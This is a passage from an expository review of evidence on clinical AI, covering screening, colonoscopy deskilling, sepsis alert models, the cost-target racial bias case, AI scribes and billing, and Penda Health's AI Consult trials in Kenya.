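Later trials tested whether AI eye screening gets more people to a specialist. In the American ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), 164 young people with diabetes received either an AI eye examination at their regular clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. In Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) studied 275 people whose screening showed they needed specialist care. Half heard the AI's result immediately, while the others waited a few days for a human grader. In the AI group, 52% went to the specialist, compared with 40% of the others. Speed probably mattered more than accuracy here. Neither trial measured the effect on patients' sight.

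Practical problems can erase the advantage. When Google researchers observed their own system in Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the room was not dark enough (Beede et al., 2020). Patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy.

In tuberculosis screening, a model scores each chest X-ray, and people with high scores take a sputum test, which is more accurate but more expensive. Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five commercial products on the X-rays of almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists, and each could have halved the number of sputum tests while catching over 90% of cases. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

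In a randomised trial in Malawi, MacPherson and colleagues (2021) assigned adults who came to a clinic with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an X-ray read by software. After eight weeks, 15 of the 497 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of 473 in usual care and 8 of 492 with HIV testing alone. The typical wait for treatment was one day instead of eleven. The counts are small. The trial also tested the whole service, including the X-ray itself, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the software.

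### Finding polyps during a colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. AI for colonoscopy analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Researchers usually judge it by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

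The trials mostly favour AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results from routine practice have been less consistent. During a three-month rollout at Stanford, Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep the system. A German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no benefit for highly experienced endoscopists.

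A much larger study suggests that the benefit can extend beyond trials. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 42 randomly selected facilities received the devices and 97 served as controls, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose significantly where the devices were available, regardless of the doctor's skill.

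It is much less clear that finding more adenomas this way prevents cancer. Many of the additional ones are tiny. In the trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, doctors using AI found more adenomas per patient, but about the same number of advanced ones, which are the most likely to become cancer. The pooled trials show a small increase in the share of patients with advanced growths, from 11.5% to 12.7%. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using AI also remove between 11% and 39% more polyps that were never going to become cancer, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

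For that reason, the American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against the technology. A 2026 conference report, described in the HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, did link AI to fewer cancers between colonoscopies. But it compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025, and much else in colonoscopy could have changed in between.

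### Do doctors lose their skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility that AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. The Polish study used records from four centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

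The detection rate in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of 27 years in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a system that points things out become less attentive when it is off.

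The main difficulty is that Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the vacant appointments with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou points out that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

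The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it. It seems at least as likely that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

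By contrast, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed one centre for three years and covered over 4,700 matched colonoscopies, found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A prospective trial mentioned in the review of bowel-cancer AI found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. On this evidence, a loss of skill is plausible but unproven, and a drop as large as the one in Poland within three months seems unlikely to be typical.

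If the effect is real, it also makes the trials harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked good in earlier colonoscopy trials partly because exposure to it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking who did the unaided procedures in each trial. The same question applies to MASAI, where radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI. If reading with AI made them less careful in the sessions without it, the trial overstated the benefit of AI. There is no sign of this in the published results, but the trial's design could not have revealed it.

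A loss of skill would matter more if doctors often had to work without AI. In MASAI the AI failed to score 0.7% of examinations. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says better technology has since made that skill less necessary. The comparison is only partly comforting, because a radiologist may not know that the AI has missed a tumour, unlike a surgeon whose keyhole operation has failed.

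### Most approved devices have no such trials

The MASAI trial is unusual because regulators approve devices by intended use and often require no trial in patients. Lin and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023, most of them for imaging. Only six summaries included data from a randomised trial, and only three included patient outcomes. Nearly half did not give the study design. The summaries understate the evidence somewhat, since researchers often run trials after a product is on sale, but there are far too few of these trials to cover the remaining devices.

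Even a good trial covers only the software version it tested. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that buys the current product probably gets a better one than MASAI tested, but the evidence for that comes from past scans, not a trial. Vara updated its software ten times during the PRAIM study.

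## AI that predicts which patients will deteriorate

Many hospitals run models that rescore every patient throughout the day from the electronic record, whereas a mammogram reader scores an examination once. The models warn staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. They are often simpler than image readers and contribute about as little to frontier development. Their results have been more mixed, partly because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

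### From the record to the bedside

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or slight confusion, have many other causes.

The best-known model comes from Epic Systems, which makes record software for hospitals. Its first version, released in 2018, used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a score. The inputs were demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Epic's software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes and shows an alert if it passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor then has to notice the alert, examine the patient, decide whether the alert is right and start treatment.

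Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 7% of them, or 700, develop sepsis. If the model has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, then

true alarms = 700 × 0.33 = 231

false alarms = 9,300 × 0.17 = 1,581

Only 231 of the 1,812 alarms are correct, or about one in eight, and the model misses the other 469 patients with sepsis. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common sepsis is. If only 2% of patients had it, the same model would give 66 true alarms and 1,666 false ones, so one alarm in 26 would be correct.

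Even a true alarm may change nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that staff already suspect sepsis in half of the 231 patients, respond promptly to half of the remaining alarms, and save one in 20 of those patients by treating them earlier:

lives saved = 231 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 3

If staff responded to only 13% of the alarms, the model would save less than one life, and doubling its sensitivity would save less than one more.

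### The Epic sepsis model

The accuracy figures in this example are close to those that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic model. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and that 12% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

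Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

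The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score after that adds little information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These are apparently AUROCs, which would make the last figure barely better than chance. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

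Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it.

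| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better. At the 88% specificity it reached in Oregon, the hospital with 10,000 admissions would get 420 true alarms and 1,116 false ones, so more than one in four alarms would be correct. It also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

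These figures count each patient once, so they understate the workload. The model scored the typical Michigan patient 93 times, and any of those scores could trigger an alert. Counting each score separately, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

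The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The model is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The study was not designed to test whether either version saves lives.

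### TREWS and the value of a quick response

The evidence on deaths is better for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how TREWS was trained on five years of records and accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. In response to clinicians' feedback, the developers changed one hospital's version to alert only after a sign of organ trouble. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient visits, with a sensitivity of 82%. Staff recorded an assessment of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 38% is not strictly comparable with Epic's 12%, because the staff who received the TREWS alerts also judged them.

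Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, from roughly 18 deaths per 100 patients to 14. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients the system also flagged as high risk, and notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the technology.

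This evidence is observational, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond early or late. A ward with enough nurses probably answers alerts sooner and also gives better care in other ways. Clinicians may also confirm a typical, easily treated case faster than one in a patient with several illnesses. The adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the bias could instead make early responses look less helpful than they are.

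Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study also can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Staff might have recognised many of these patients anyway. The result supports answering sepsis alerts promptly, but is weaker evidence for installing the system.

A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured patient outcomes or treatment after an alert. One was a randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with about 60% without them. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, though faster treatment doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. According to Kayser (2026), in *AI Chief*, Philip Payne, who is in charge of AI at the US hospital group BJC HealthCare,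 told a conference that "outcomes are everything", and he warns against relying on measures of process just because they are easy to collect.

### Trials that counted deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Taiwanese trial that did measure deaths. It tested a model that uses electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors. For patients randomly assigned to the AI group, the doctor received a report, and a warning if the risk was high.

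Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). That is about one fewer death per 140 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk recordings, as expected if the warnings were responsible. Their risk of death was 31% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). Consultant Live reports that these patients also received more intensive care than the high-risk patients whose doctors got no warning. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the confidence interval is very wide. The trial is strong evidence that a warning can save lives. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, another review, notes that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in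 the system, so an independent team still needs to repeat the trial.

Other heart-trace alerts have had different results. The same review describes a trial of 43,234 patients that tested a model for detecting a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen an artery. The median wait for that treatment among emergency patients fell from 96 minutes to 82. A 2025 trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a model for detecting hearts that pump weakly, which doctors confirm with an ultrasound scan. Doctors scanned 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the control group, and deaths did not differ significantly. Both were secondary outcomes, but the similar scan rates may explain the similar death rates, because warnings that don't lead to more scans are unlikely to lead to much more treatment.

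The largest reported effect on deaths comes from CONCERN, which scores patients by how nurses record their care. Worried nurses tend to check patients more often and write more notes than the rules require, and the model detects these patterns. It shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon, without interrupting anyone. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports a trial of 60,893 hospital stays, in which 74 units in four US hospitals were randomly assigned to use the system or not. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN (181 deaths compared with 265), and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common.

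A reduction of 36% is surprisingly large for an icon, and the researchers' method of counting deaths may exaggerate it. They counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event, so they left out patients who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there. The CONCERN group had about 100 fewer counted deaths and about 100 more transfers than expected, based on the adjusted ratios. Most transferred patients presumably survived, so the counting method probably explains only part of the reduction.

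The researchers also excluded patients who received do-not-resuscitate orders before any such event. If the warnings prompted earlier conversations about dying, this exclusion could have removed some of the sickest patients from the CONCERN group. The control group had more intensive care units, 12 compared with 9, though the analysis adjusted for this. The paper reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its own averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours differ by 8.6%.

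CONCERN probably helped, but the size of the benefit will remain uncertain until others repeat the trial. Liu points out in a summary for doctors that hospitals would also need enough intensive care beds for the extra transfers. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomised trial at several hospitals in South Korea, which should provide more evidence on systems of this kind.

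### A model with the wrong target

A model can predict its target accurately and still lead to unfair treatment if the target is a poor substitute for what the hospital cares about. The best-documented case is a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care over the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients were the sickest. Those in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45%.

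*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers found little racial bias when they checked the scores against costs. In the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. They then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes.

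The model did not use race as an input. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. By predicting these lower costs accurately, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

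Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

To test whether the target was to blame, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
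|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but was worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some bias could remain even in a count of illnesses, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record.

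The error was easier to find and fix because the model was narrow. It gave each patient a single score, so the researchers could check that score against later costs and illness, trace the error to the target the model was trained to predict, and change only that. A general model's training would have no single target for "need" that they could replace. If its rankings of patients were biased, they would have to try new instructions or further fine-tuning, then test the rankings again.

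However, the model's narrow purpose did not guarantee that anyone would examine it. Health systems were already using it on millions of patients when the study appeared. Most such models are proprietary, and outsiders can rarely get the scores, costs and health records needed to check them.

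## Clinical assistants built on general language models

Hospitals and clinics use sepsis models to score patients, and since about 2023 they have also been buying products that read and write ordinary language. Most of these products run on general-purpose models. Researchers have now tested two kinds in randomised trials: AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the clinician's notes, and decision aids, which read the record as the clinician types it and warn of possible mistakes. Each product does one job, but neither is a narrow system, because it runs on a general-purpose model.

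### How an AI scribe works

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough. With her permission, the doctor records the visit on a phone. A speech-recognition model turns the sound into text and labels who said what. The software sends this transcript to a language model with instructions to rewrite it as a clinical note. The model leaves out the small talk and sorts the rest under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it.

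A hospital that builds such a tool itself can still depend on an AI developer. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital developed in-house. Note Buddy can follow a conversation that switches between English, Mandarin and Malay by sending the transcript to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

An AI scribe has to interpret a conversation, whereas dictation software only takes down what a doctor chooses to say. The scribe can therefore omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out. If a patient mentions that her sister has asthma, the note might say that the patient has it, and the next doctor may well believe it.

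### Time saved and burnout

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial so far, held at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 doctors in 14 specialties were randomly assigned to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. DAX made no significant difference to the time spent per note.

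These averages include visits in which the doctor didn't use the scribe. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, and if all the time saved came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds per visit.

A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect, perhaps because its clinicians used the tool more. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes 66 clinicians who started using a scribe called Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. The typical clinician used it for 71% of notes. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (95% confidence interval 15 to 26). Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of measurements.

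Observational data from five American academic centres fall in the same range. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports on 8,581 clinicians, about a fifth of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than they otherwise would have, and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. These time savings are far below the 69% reduction in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated consultations.

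Scribes seem to reduce burnout more than the time they save would explain. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians reporting high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, but their sense of professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe, including the one that saved no measurable time. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers in the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the minutes saved "are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

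There are two explanations, and both are probably true. A doctor who doesn't have to type can look at the patient and worry less about forgetting something, which is roughly what clinicians in Wisconsin said in interviews. Doctors also know whether they have a scribe. The Wisconsin clinicians had to be willing to use the tool, and people who have just received something they wanted may give happier answers in a survey.

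A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, calls the evidence limited because two products account for most of the studies and a new study could easily find no effect on burnout.

### Errors in the notes

Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, almost 8,000 sampled notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a language model appears to have done the grading. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 AI notes with notes that clinicians wrote for the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

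None of these figures is an error rate like a mammogram reader's, and even a proper error rate might not stay valid for long. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor can change the product without notice, so a scribe in week 15 may not work as it did in week 2. Their hospital now checks its usage figures every two weeks for unexplained shifts.

### Longer notes and larger bills

AI scribes tend to produce longer notes, according to a recent study that Adrian Wong describes in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (2026). In the United States, this affects what patients and insurers pay. A clinic usually bills for each visit at a price that depends on how complex the visit was, and the note has to justify the price. If a doctor deals with three problems but writes down only one, the clinic can charge only for a simple visit. A scribe will probably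 record all three, so the clinic can charge more.

Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports findings from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology. One health system gained $1,004 in monthly revenue per provider. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays roughly $40 more for a follow-up visit at the next level of complexity, so billing about 25 visits a month one level higher would be enough to produce that gain.

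Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Trang (2026) of the news site STAT that investors, insurers and providers agreed in private that scribes were raising "coding intensity". Some buyers now want this increase. Advisory Board (2026) describes a hospital executive who first called scribes "magic" for bringing joy back to medicine and now presses for "coding uplift".

How much this adds to national spending is uncertain. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC forecasts a 9% rise in employers' medical costs next year. The forecast lists scribes and similar software among the largest causes but does not separate scribes from the rest. Blue Cross insurers put the cost of AI-assisted hospital coding at $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*), but that estimate concerns coding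 tools and comes from companies that pay the bills. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead.

The billing companies have a point. In Wisconsin, professional coders found that diagnosis codes matched the notes better when the AI scribe had written the notes, so some of the extra charges may be for work that doctors used to do without billing. Patients still pay more for the same care. A clinic with a fixed budget would have no incentive to bill more, and might save money instead. The Wisconsin health system cut the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which reduced its costs by $4.4 million.

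### How AI Consult checks a clinician's work

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and treats everything from infant fevers to chest pain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first tried hand-written rules that reminded staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other improvements, these rules raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they could not cover the variety of patients, so Penda turned to a language model.

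Its current tool, AI Consult, works in the background. When a clinical officer clicks out of a completed field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The accompanying instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer still makes the decision. If the officer changes the plan, the software checks it again.

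Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version ran only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the treatment and found it awkward to change.

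### The first Penda study

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions published for the main study period.

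| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

If the ratings are right, AI Consult prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. But the raters often disagreed. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the raters didn't know who had the tool, their disagreement alone should not have biased the results in its favour.

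A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. An officer who gave good advice but did not write it down would look worse than one who wrote it down after a warning. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care.

OpenAI supplied the study's model, paid for the research, selected the raters, helped with the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. This made an independent trial more important, though it doesn't invalidate the result.

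Installing the software achieved little on its own. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool, but stayed at 40% among those who couldn't see the warnings. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings. They may have been learning from it, in contrast to the loss of skill suspected among Polish endoscopists. They may also have been learning to write notes that didn't trigger warnings.

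Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Visits took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

### A randomised trial that followed patients

A second trial began at Penda days after the first study ended, this time funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with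 the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

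The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. The result rules out a benefit that large but not a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 2,000 records. They rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better in the AI group, where the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater on each. The earlier caution applies more strongly here, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The groups did not differ on specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics or new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

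The doctors judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed only 20% of the warnings fully and another 57% partly. The doctors thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. As with sepsis alerts, the problem was how people responded to the warnings. This trial did not include the coaching that had helped in the first study.

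The model cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software, and spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15. At that price, even a small benefit could justify using the tool.

### When patients ask a chatbot themselves

Both products put a clinician between the model and the patient. Many people now ask a chatbot directly, and the best evidence on how well that works comes from Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what condition might be responsible and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, one of two other language models, or whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

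The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. They did no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to go for care.

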